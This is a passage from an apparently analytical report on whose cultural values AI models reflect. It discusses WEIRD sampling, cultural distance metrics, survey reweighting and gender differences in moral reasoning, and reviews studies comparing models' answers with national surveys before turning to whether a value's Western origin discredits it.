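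The findings on moral reasoning are more relevant to what an AI assistant does. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed three levels of moral development. Children judge an act by its consequences for themselves, most people later judge by the rules of their group, and some reach a "post-conventional" level, where they reason from abstract principles of justice and individual rights. Henrich and colleagues cite a review of data from 27 countries that found post-conventional reasoning in every urban Western sample and in no small-scale society. A lack of schooling can't fully explain the difference, because academics at Kuwait University scored below the norms for Western adults.

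It is more plausible that Kohlberg placed his own society's morality at the top level than that most of the world has yet to reach it. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues distinguish an ethic of autonomy, concerned with harm and rights, from an ethic of community, concerned with the duties of one's role, and an ethic of divinity, concerned with what degrades a person. University-educated Americans reason almost exclusively in terms of autonomy, while less educated Americans use the other two as well. The advice to the friend in Indonesia came from the ethic of autonomy. An adviser who started from community would have asked what a son or nephew owes. On this evidence, the tendency to start from autonomy may come as much from education as from nationality.

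### Measuring cultural distance

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, proposed a number for how far apart two populations are. They borrowed it from population genetics, where the *fixation index* measures how far two populations differ in their gene variants, and treated survey questions like places on the genome and answers like variants. For one question,

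distance = (D_total − D_within) / D_total

Here D_total is the chance that two people drawn at random from the combined populations give different answers, and D_within is the chance that two people from the same population do. Suppose that 70 percent of one population and 30 percent of another say yes, and that the two populations count equally. Then D_total is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, D_within is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the distance is (0.50 − 0.42)/0.50 = 0.16. The distance would be 0 if both populations answered in the same proportions, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no. The overall distance is the average over all questions.

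The answers came from the World Values Survey, which questioned 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. People in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others, so the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" to avoid mistaking a difference in answering style for a difference in belief.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
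|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Indonesia | 0.178 | 0.167 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

The distance between the United States and China is close to the 0.16 in the example. By the same arithmetic, the distance between the United States and Canada corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42 on a typical yes-or-no question. The distances don't match the category "Western" well, since Norway is further from the United States than Japan is, and Singapore is closer than Britain. The countries also don't fall along a single line. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, and about equally far from China, yet they are 0.261 apart, which is further than the United States is from Egypt.

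The measure can detect only differences on questions in the survey. If Egyptians and Americans differ over something that nobody thought to include, the measured distance between them will be too small.

### Is WEIRD too crude a category?

Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, argues that the world doesn't divide neatly into WEIRD people and the rest, and that lumping the rest together represents their lives poorly. The Association for Psychological Science has published a related warning that researchers who compare a WEIRD sample with a non-WEIRD one often ignore variation within each country, which can give a misleading picture of how cultures differ. *Beyond Behavior* (2020), a study of how parents think about children's helpfulness, adds that the WEIRD label risks reviving simplistic two-way comparisons while migration is mixing cultures.

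The distance figures support the critics. Muthukrishna and his co-authors also compared regions within large populations and found an average distance of 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and only 0.01 in the United States. On average, two regions of India are about as far apart as the United States and Japan, so a developer who recruits two hundred raters in Bangalore cannot assume that their values represent India as a whole.

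Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich (2020), two of whom helped coin the term, replied in *Beyond WEIRD* that it was meant to make researchers more aware of narrow samples. They say it had no theory behind it and did not imply that WEIRD or non-WEIRD populations are uniform. They point out that the original article had whole sections on differences among Western countries and among Americans. The encyclopedia compares the misuse of the term to discovering penguins and then calling every other creature a "non-penguin", a category that includes cobras, robins and octopuses, which have little in common.

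The reply is fair to the 2010 article, but it doesn't prevent the misuse. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) quotes a principle that Anthropic used to train a model to prefer the response least likely to offend "a non-western audience". A model can hardly follow that principle without treating people in Lagos and Seoul as one audience. WEIRD is still useful as a warning about a sample already collected, but it gives little help in deciding whom to ask next. A measured distance is more useful for that decision.

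### Four kinds of error

A developer who sets out to learn people's values can ask the wrong people. More than a million people in 233 countries and territories used a website called the Moral Machine to judge whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't save everyone. Apicella and colleagues note that all of them had internet access, had sought out moral dilemmas online, and could read one of only ten languages. A sample that large almost eliminates random error but doesn't correct for this selection. When other researchers put similar dilemmas to the Tseltal Maya in Mexico, the participants thought standing by while someone came to harm was as bad as causing the harm, whereas the online participants made an important distinction between the two.

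Questions can also assume one culture's concepts. Psychologists had described morality with five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, hierarchy and purity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that research in Iran found a sixth, *qeirat*, roughly "honour", which didn't appear in a WEIRD sample even when the researchers looked for it. Rating forms for AI can have the same problem. OpenAI asked the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. A rater who thought an answer dishonoured a family would have had to call it harmful or leave the objection out.

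Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran into a similar gap when they analysed PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. To classify the replies, they adopted a list of values based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They then added two subjects that respondents often raised but the list lacked: whether a model should act like a human and whether it should seek a relationship with the user. A survey that only let people tick values on the original list would have missed both subjects, however widely it recruited. In *Psychology's Weird Problems*, Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue more generally that the original critique was too narrow, because psychology's theories and methods are WEIRD as well as its participants.

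Even a question that makes sense everywhere can change meaning in translation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the Global AI Dialogues, in which people in several countries broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to mean that its output should be good, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean that the AI should adapt to the learner. They also cite an argument that *jinkō chinō*, the Japanese term for artificial intelligence, suggests wisdom, emotion and sociability, which the English term doesn't. People in Tokyo and London may therefore have different things in mind when they say how they want AI to behave.

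PRISM avoided translation by recruiting only English speakers, which left out everyone else. Even in one language, people meant different things by the same word. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but some respondents wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views.

Finally, even when a developer asks the right people a good question, pooling the answers can hide their disagreements. In PRISM, truthfulness was the only value that at least a quarter of respondents asked for. Some respondents wanted a model that behaves like a human and others wanted one that doesn't, and they also disagreed about whether it should have safety restrictions. Training a single reward model on these answers may lead to a mildly human manner that neither side asked for, or to the larger side's preference nearly every time.

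Many respondents had also suggested resolving the disagreement by distinguishing what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. A rater who only picks the better of two answers can't express that distinction. Averages also hide such disagreement when countries are compared. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on a well-known index of individualism, but Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Brazilians differ from one another in their beliefs and values much more than Turks do.

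### Who takes part in research on AI fairness

Narrow samples are also common in research on AI fairness. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, examined 128 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. In 84 percent of these papers, all participants came from Western countries, and in 63 percent, all came from the United States. The review covered only the roughly 31 percent of papers in the proceedings whose participants had a clear country of origin. Most of the diversity came from researchers who conducted their own interviews or surveys locally.

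In a neighbouring field, *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies of how people interact with robots. For 568 of them, the reviewers couldn't tell from the published report whether the participants were Western. Where they could, they counted 203 Western samples and 69 others.

More recent work is broader but still skewed towards Western participants. PRISM covers 75 countries, but only its British and American samples match a national census. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to let the public help write a model's constitution, and it was restricted to American citizens.

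### What reweighting can repair

Survey researchers usually correct an unbalanced sample by counting some answers more heavily than others. Suppose, for example, that group A makes up 90 percent of a developer's respondents but 15 percent of the population the model will serve, and that everyone else is in group B. Suppose also that 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B favour some rule, perhaps that a model should put an adult's own wishes before his parents'.

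Support in the sample = 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.66

Support in the population = 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.36

The developer would announce a two-thirds majority for a rule that nearly two thirds of the population do not support, even though every respondent answered honestly and the calculations were correct.

The developer reweights the sample by multiplying each answer by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample. An answer from group A counts as 0.15/0.90, or one sixth, and an answer from group B as 0.85/0.10, or 8.5. The weighted estimate is 36 percent, which is correct.

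The cost is precision. With 1,000 respondents, 850 of the 1,000 units of weight now rest on the 100 people in group B. A common formula gives the size of an ordinary random sample that would be about as precise:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × (1/6)² + 100 × 8.5²) = 1,000,000 / 7,250 ≈ 138

After weighting, the 1,000 answers the developer paid for are only as precise as about 138 unweighted ones, so the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 8. Weighting is still worthwhile, since the unweighted figure was wrong by 30 points.

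Weighting also assumes that the 100 people from group B resemble the rest of group B. If the developer found them on an English-language website for paid tasks, they may well be younger, richer and closer to group A in outlook. Suppose that 45 percent of them favour the rule, compared with 30 percent of group B as a whole. The weighted estimate then rises to 49 percent, and the developer reports an even split. Each unusual respondent counts 8.5 times, so the weights magnify the mistake. Weighting also can't correct a badly framed question or a mistranslated word, because it only changes how much each answer counts.

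### Kohlberg's boys and Gilligan's objection

The acronym WEIRD leaves out gender, but Kohlberg's sample was limited by gender too. He based his theory of moral development on 84 boys, whom he followed for more than twenty years. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in her book *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had derived a scale of human development from boys and then used it to judge girls.

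Gilligan's best-known example uses one of Kohlberg's dilemmas, in which a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his wife and has to decide whether to steal it. Jake, aged eleven, says Heinz should steal it because a life is worth more than money. Amy, also eleven, wonders whether Heinz could borrow the money or talk to the druggist, and worries about what would happen to the wife if he went to prison. On Kohlberg's scale, Jake scores about a full stage higher than Amy because he ranks two principles. Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question, about how to keep relationships intact, and that the scale didn't measure this ethic of care.

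This argument contains two testable claims. One is that women score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale. Walker (1984), in *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning*, reviewed 108 samples and found clear differences between the sexes in only eight. Where adult men scored higher, they often had more education or better jobs than the women. Kohlberg and his colleagues had revised the scoring by then, so Walker's review doesn't fully vindicate the early versions, but it does show that a scale built on boys need not rank women lower.

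The other claim is that women reason mainly in terms of care and men in terms of justice. *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (Jaffee and Hyde, 2000) combined the available studies. Women averaged 0.28 standard deviations higher than men on care, and men averaged 0.19 higher than women on justice. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, the difference in care means that a randomly chosen woman would show more concern with care than a randomly chosen man about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

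Gilligan was right that the scale neglected care, but the later evidence doesn't support treating care as a women's morality. It also suggests that the lack of girls was not the main reason the scale neglected care. If men reason about care nearly as often as women do, Kohlberg could have found plenty of such reasoning in his 84 boys by asking about something other than conflicts between rules. Adding 84 girls while keeping the same dilemmas and scoring might have changed little.

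### Differences in values and in ratings

Values in general show a similar pattern. Schwartz and Rubel (2005), in *Sex Differences in Value Priorities*, analysed data from 77,528 people in 127 samples from 70 countries. Men gave somewhat more importance to power, achievement, pleasure, stimulation and self-direction, and women to the welfare of people close to them and of people in general. The median difference was 0.15 and the largest, for power, was 0.32. Culture explained much more of the variation than sex did. Self-direction is close to what this report has called autonomy, so an assistant that favours autonomy leans slightly towards men's values, and much more towards the values of some cultures than others.

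This helps with a difficulty Harding noticed, which is that theorists had attributed much the same traits to women and to Africans. If an assistant prefers rules and individual choice to care and obligation, the reason is more likely to be its builders' culture and education than their sex.

Differences between men's and women's preferences also vary by country. Apicella and colleagues describe a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries that measured patience, trust, altruism, and willingness to take risks, return favours and retaliate. Men and women differed more in richer countries and in countries with greater gender equality, though researchers dispute why. This gives developers a reason not to treat women in Boston as representative of women in general.

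Unlike the studies above, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge a model's answers. It collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them as 28 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. When the researchers trained separate models on different groups' ratings, the models behaved differently.

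The effect of gender is inconsistent, however. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) used a sample that matched the American population in sex, age and race, and found no significant difference between men and women in how offensive they found online comments. This may be partly because people, rather than an AI, wrote the comments. A rater's gender probably matters for some kinds of judgement and hardly at all for others.

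### Correcting for a male standpoint

These effect sizes allow a rough estimate of how much a balanced pool of raters would change the results. If men and women differ by 0.28 on a yes-or-no question, as they do on care, and the whole population splits evenly, about 44 percent of men and 56 percent of women would say yes. In a pool that is 90 percent male, 46 percent would say yes instead of 50. For the median difference in values, 0.15, the error would be about 2 points. In the example of groups A and B, an equally lopsided sample produced an error of 30 points.

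If a developer can correct only one imbalance among respondents, culture or education should therefore usually come before gender. But balancing the sexes takes little effort, because women are easy to recruit wherever men are. An average over broad values can also hide a large gap between men and women on a particular subject. They might agree about fairness in general but disagree about whether a model's joke amounts to harassment. A developer can check for such gaps by comparing men's and women's ratings on each question before pooling them.

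The estimate also covers only the answers. Kohlberg's case suggests that a male standpoint can do more damage through the choice of dilemmas and the rules for scoring them, and balancing the pool of raters changes neither the dilemmas nor the rules. Women who only compare finished answers have no say in which situations the model faces during training. Developers would have to invite them to write some of those situations, such as a daughter deciding whether to give up her job to look after her father, and to help decide what a good answer would contain.

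## Whose values do current models express when the user specifies none?

Researchers who want to compare a model's values with people's usually give the model a questionnaire that many people have already answered. The most common choice is the World Values Survey, which also supplied the cultural distances in the previous section. The survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981, according to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes The Economist. If a model's answers are closest to Canada's, that is a first indication that it favours Canadian values when the user specifies none.

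### Matching a model to a country

The researcher gives the model a survey question and its answer options, normally in a fresh conversation that mentions no country. Models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researcher asks it many times and takes the average or the most common answer. The next step is to convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a ten-point question doesn't count for more than a four-point one:

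rescaled answer = (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

A 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.5. The researcher converts the human answers from each country the same way, calculates how far the model's answers are from them, and ranks the countries by that distance.

There are several reasonable ways to calculate "how far", and they can disagree. Here are invented average answers from a model and two countries, where 0 is full disagreement and 1 is full agreement:

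| Statement | Model | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce can be justified | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Most people can be trusted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Children should learn obedience | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| The state should provide for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On the first three statements alone, the average gap between the model and country A is (0.30 + 0 + 0.30)/3 = 0.20, and for country B it is (0.15 + 0 + 0.15)/3 = 0.10, so the model is closer to B. Correlation gives the opposite result. It measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, and it is +1 for A and −1 for B. The model leans the same way as A on every statement, but less strongly.

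With the fourth statement included, the average gap becomes 0.60/4 = 0.15 for A and 0.70/4 = 0.175 for B, so A is now closer by this measure too. Adding one statement has changed the ranking, although the model is the same.

Real models also tend to give moderate answers. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. A measure based on average gaps tends to match such a model with the country with the most moderate averages.

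Averages can also hide disagreement within a country. If half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, its average is the same as that of a model that always picks the midpoint, although nobody in the country holds the model's view. Some researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people would have to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. On a five-point question, everyone in the divided country would have to move two steps out of a possible four, so the distance is 0.5, while the difference between the averages is 0.

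### What the early studies found

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave the survey to GPT, the family of OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. They sampled 1,000 responses to each question, about as many as a national survey collects, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. They measured GPT's similarity to each country by correlating GPT's average answers with those of the country's respondents across all the questions.

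A country's similarity to GPT fell as its cultural distance from the United States increased. The correlation was −0.70 over the 49 countries with a known distance, so distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity. As a check, Atari and colleagues also correlated similarity with the UN's Human Development Index (0.85), the logarithm of national income per person (0.85) and the share of the population online (0.69). In 2023, a country's prosperity seemed to predict its similarity to GPT at least as well as its cultural closeness to the United States did.

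When Atari and colleagues grouped countries by their answers, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. But even the closest countries weren't necessarily similar to GPT, which was an outlier among all the human populations on two of the main dimensions of variation.

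They also gave GPT tasks with no questions about values. In one, GPT had to choose which two of three things belong together, for example shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD populations tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to one category, while many others pair hair with shampoo, because people use one on the other. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In another task, GPT had to give ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal attributes, whereas people in many societies would more often mention their family and social roles.

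*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compares models with demographic groups inside the United States. Two OpenAI models that usually gave liberal answers gave notably conservative ones on religion, so a single label such as "liberal" can misdescribe a model. Durmus and colleagues combined questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center into a dataset that later studies use to compare models with countries. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia) also compares models' answers with human rights principles.

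Tao and colleagues placed five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on an established map of 107 countries and territories, reproduced in EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map*. One axis runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as personal freedom and tolerance. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The models consistently favoured self-expression but varied considerably on the traditional–secular axis. QOSHE's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025), a newspaper column, reports that in what appears to be the same study, GPT's answers clustered with those of English-speaking Protestant societies and diverged from common opinion in the Philippines and Nigeria.

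The Economist ran a similar test on 25 recent models in June 2026, and Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) describes the results. All but one of the models fell on the self-expression half of the map, and none resembled the countries of Latin America or Africa. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went further than Sweden, so a Chinese company's model can fall at the Scandinavian end of this map even though Chinese and American models may describe political figures differently.

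The exception was Talkie, whose developers trained it on texts published before 1931. Its answers were more conservative and less secular than the other models', but still less traditional than those of Latin American or African countries. This is only one unusual model, but it suggests that some of the values people call Western in models' answers were not widely held in the West a century ago.

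### Which letter of WEIRD matters?

Western countries tend to be rich, and people in rich countries tend to have more schooling, so a simple correlation can't show which of these traits a model's answers follow. In *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tried to separate them. They scored 64 countries and territories on each letter of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), using, for example, average years of schooling for "educated" and national income per person for "rich". For "Western" they used the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations. They then used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each population's answers to 47 questions about social values were from those of GPT-3.5 Instruct.

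Each letter predicted a better fit on its own. When Qi and colleagues put all five into one regression, only "rich" and "Western" remained significant. Their standardised coefficients, which put the predictors on a common scale, were −0.47 for "rich" and −0.32 for "Western", where a negative number means a smaller distance. The result for "Western" was barely significant (p = 0.047). With 64 countries and predictors that overlap this much, the order could easily change in another sample, but the study gives no reason to treat the West as the main factor.

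Qi and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 Instruct represented East Asia and Russia relatively well when told to act as an average person in a named country. This shows that the model could imitate people there better than people in many poorer countries, but that is weak evidence about its defaults. Even the "default" prompt told the model to act as an average person in an unnamed country, so its answers may reflect how it portrays an average person more than the values behind its advice. The model was also old by 2025. Qi and colleagues chose it because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more often and gave probabilities too extreme to compare with human answers.

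### Differences between people in the same country

National averages can't show whether a model's values are closer to a professor's or a cleaner's. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Medium 3.5. The study avoided the World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen its questions and published results in training.

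Each model answered each question 20 times, in English, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer. They then scored its agreement with every respondent on every question:

agreement = 1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / number of options

On a five-point question, an answer one step away from the model's answer scores 0.8. A respondent's alignment with the model is their average score over all the questions. The table shows some of the differences in alignment between groups, averaged over the ten models, along with their equivalents in steps on a five-point question.

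| Groups (closer to the models first) | Difference in score | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People who feel most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

Alignment also rose with education, with a noticeable jump from master's degrees to doctorates. This supports the usual description of AI's values as academic, but the models' stated values don't lean towards men's. Women were slightly closer to the models than men were. Only Claude Opus 4.7 reversed this order, and by very little. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain this, since most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. Men may still have had more influence on which situations developers train for.

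The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger than the gap between any two social groups. The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to have the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, so they weren't a by-product of, say, Sweden having more graduates. A person's country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in alignment, depending on the model, about as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Country and social characteristics combined explained much more than either alone.

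This result depended on the choice of questions, much as in the invented example. The survey includes 21 short portraits of fictional people, based on Schwartz's theory of values, and respondents rate how similar they are to each one. When the researchers used only these portraits, country became much less important for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium. People in Sofia and Stockholm may describe their ideals in similar terms and still disagree about what a government should do.

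The overall scores also need care, because a model can score well by choosing middle answers rather than by representing Europeans' views. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average alignment, 0.745 on the questions that every model answered, but Wightman and colleagues note that it tends to answer at the midpoint. On a five-point question, nobody is more than two steps from the middle, so a model that always chose the middle would score at least 0.6, which is higher than GPT-5.5's average of 0.581.

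### From questionnaires to advice

People are more likely to ask an assistant whether they should leave their husband than to ask it to rate how justifiable divorce is. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), by a single independent researcher, tested this kind of advice. The audit gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on behalf of users from ten countries. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while their parents are ageing at home.

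Two other language models then rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma with a question from the World Values Survey, put the country's average answer on the same scale, and subtracted it from the rating. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the local survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. Japan was the exception. Its advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training text.

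The paper's own figures give reason to doubt the size of these gaps. By its formula, a country scores exactly 1 or 5 only if every respondent gave the most extreme answer. Yet the table of survey values gives India exactly 1.00 on women's careers and Japan exactly 5.00 on divorce. Real national samples would hardly produce such scores, and a worked example elsewhere in the paper gives India 2.08 on women's careers. If the calculation stretched the scale so that the most extreme countries scored 1 and 5, it would have distorted the gaps.

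The ratings of the advice don't depend on those survey values, and they support a more modest conclusion. Replies to English prompts that named no country averaged 4.23. Replies to Nigerians were clearly individualist, averaging between 3.8 and 4.2 depending on whether the prompt named the country. Replies to Indians were balanced, averaging about 3. Replies to Japanese users averaged between 3.5 and 3.9, which is more individualist than the replies to Indians. Japan counts as an exception only because its survey value was so high, so the claim about stereotypes depends on that value being reliable.

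The two judges are a further weakness. Their instructions named the user's country, so they may have rated the same advice differently for a Nigerian and a German. Their ratings correlated at only 0.575, and no human raters checked them. One finding is less affected by these problems because it doesn't depend on comparing countries. DeepSeek-V3, one of the two judges, gave the replies an average of about 4.6 out of 5 for autonomy, with high scores in every dilemma. Jeripity Venkata left out the other judge's autonomy scores because they clustered too closely around neutral to be reliable. The models weren't individualist about everything. All three tended to recommend caution when a user wanted to challenge a manager's decision.

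Both this audit and the European study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model refused 19.5 percent of the survey prompts but none of the dilemmas. A questionnaire can therefore miss values that a model expresses when a user needs help.

### One moral for many readers

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compares morals that people wrote for stories with morals written by models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, across 14 pairings of a language with a culture. The models' morals were similar in meaning to the human ones, and human evaluators preferred the models' versions. But the models' morals varied much less across languages and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values.

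If this holds for other kinds of answers, describing the models as "Western" misses part of the problem. A model that always offers a lesson most people accept will look reasonably good in every country but leave out whatever is particular to each. The evaluators' preference also suggests why training might not correct this. If raters make one comparison at a time and choose the widely acceptable answer, nobody has to judge whether the answers as a whole have become too uniform.

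### How stable are the answers?

All of these studies assume that a model has values stable enough to measure. Röttger and colleagues found that small changes in phrasing can alter a model's answers by more than the differences the researcher wanted to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' dataset. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of the words of the answer. These changes often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their comparison, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model seemed to resemble.

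They also tested whether resemblance on a few subjects predicts resemblance on others. When they grouped countries by only a few of six standard cultural dimensions, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance. This was true of both human and model answers, so a short questionnaire is a poor guide to a culture in either case.

The values a model appears to hold can depend on whether it is offered a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. When Khan and colleagues forced a choice, GPT-4o again favoured some countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option for every pair of countries. They conclude that the answers depend largely on how researchers ask. That seems right about the ranking of lives, but forced choices may still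 be informative on other questions, because an assistant advising on a family quarrel often can't answer "no preference".

This kind of instability undermines some findings more than others. Random variation would weaken the link between a country's wealth and its similarity to a model, and wouldn't normally create one. But a systematic habit could create one if, for example, a model favoured the last option and that option was the liberal one on most questions. The best safeguard is to check whether a result reappears with different questions, scales and measures. Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

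The finding that models fit poorer and more traditional societies worst holds across several methods, including correlations, Wasserstein distances and The Economist's map. A similar pattern appears among individuals in the European Social Survey, where poorer and more religious people are further from the models. Models' answers also fall within a narrow range in more than one kind of test. The country closest to the models varies by study and has been the United States, Uruguay or Sweden. The exact gap of 0.76 points in advice and Japan's status as an exception are also not yet reliable.

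### What "Western" means here

Models' assumptions about facts are more American than their values are. Models often include American telephone numbers and drinking ages in answers for other countries, but on moral questions recent models tend to resemble Scandinavia at least as much as the United States. Norway, for example, is culturally far from the United States.

"Rich" has the widest support, both between countries and between people in the same country. *Oxford research warns ChatGPT reflects Western worldviews*, in The News, reports on a University of Oxford study of more than 20 million answers in which GPT-4o mini compared places, for instance on where people are smarter or happier. The model favoured the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia, and often put African countries last. These answers also separate rich countries from poor ones more than West from East,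 although rating a country highly isn't the same as sharing its values.

"Secular" fits nearly as well, although Protestants were closer to the models than Catholics were. "Educated" holds within Europe, but Qi and colleagues found that a country's average schooling added nothing significant once they had accounted for the other letters. Wealth, schooling and secular views tend to go together, so these studies can't show which of them a model has picked up.

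The remaining possibility is that models favour people who are well represented online. Atari and colleagues think training text is the most likely source of the pattern, but the evidence from internet use is mixed. Qi and colleagues found no link between a model's fit with a country and the number of internet users there. A measure of internet freedom explained only part of the advantage of rich and Western countries. In Europe, the people who spent the least time online and those who spent the most were both among the best represented. But internet use is a poor proxy for writing the text that developers collect, so a better test would require knowing who wrote that text.

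When applied to the values that models state, then, "Western" is shorthand for the outlook of prosperous, secular and highly educated people, which fits some parts of the West much better than others. On this evidence, the models' answers are further from the values of a devout Bulgarian who struggles to pay the bills than from those of almost anyone in Stockholm, though both live in Europe.

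## Is the Western or academic origin of a value a reason to reject it?

Current models may favour the values of prosperous, secular and highly educated people, but those could still be good values. People who object to a value because of its origin usually have one of four arguments in mind: its holders would believe in it whether or not it was right, other people are better placed to judge, nobody may impose it on people who don't accept it, or no value is valid outside its own culture. The default in the Indonesian family dispute, that an adult's own wishes come before his family's, is a useful test of all four.

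### The argument from origin

1. Designers believe that an adult's own wishes come first because of where they grew up and studied.
2. That background would have given them the belief whether or not it was correct.
3. If someone would hold a belief whether or not it was correct, the belief is unjustified.

On this argument, the designers' belief is unjustified and they have no business building it into an assistant.

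The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed the same problem in his own education. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he recalls learning at Oxford to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone there, even though students at both universities could read the same arguments.

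A common objection is that this commits the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim by its source. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake, but chemists accept it because the evidence supports it. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that a Western origin makes a value false, but the argument above is about whether the designers have good reason for their belief. If you learn that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may still be at 20 degrees, but you need another thermometer to find out.

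A more serious problem with the argument is that it undermines every standpoint equally. An Indonesian uncle who puts family harmony first also learned that at home. If upbringing disqualifies a value, it disqualifies his too, and the developer has no values left to use as a default. To reject only Western values, a critic would have to show that Western upbringings or universities are worse than others at producing correct moral beliefs.

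One reply is that people should be more suspicious of beliefs that benefit those who hold them. A company that sells an assistant to individuals gains when they consult the assistant instead of their elders. But elders also benefit when the young defer to them, so this reason for suspicion isn't specific to Western values either.

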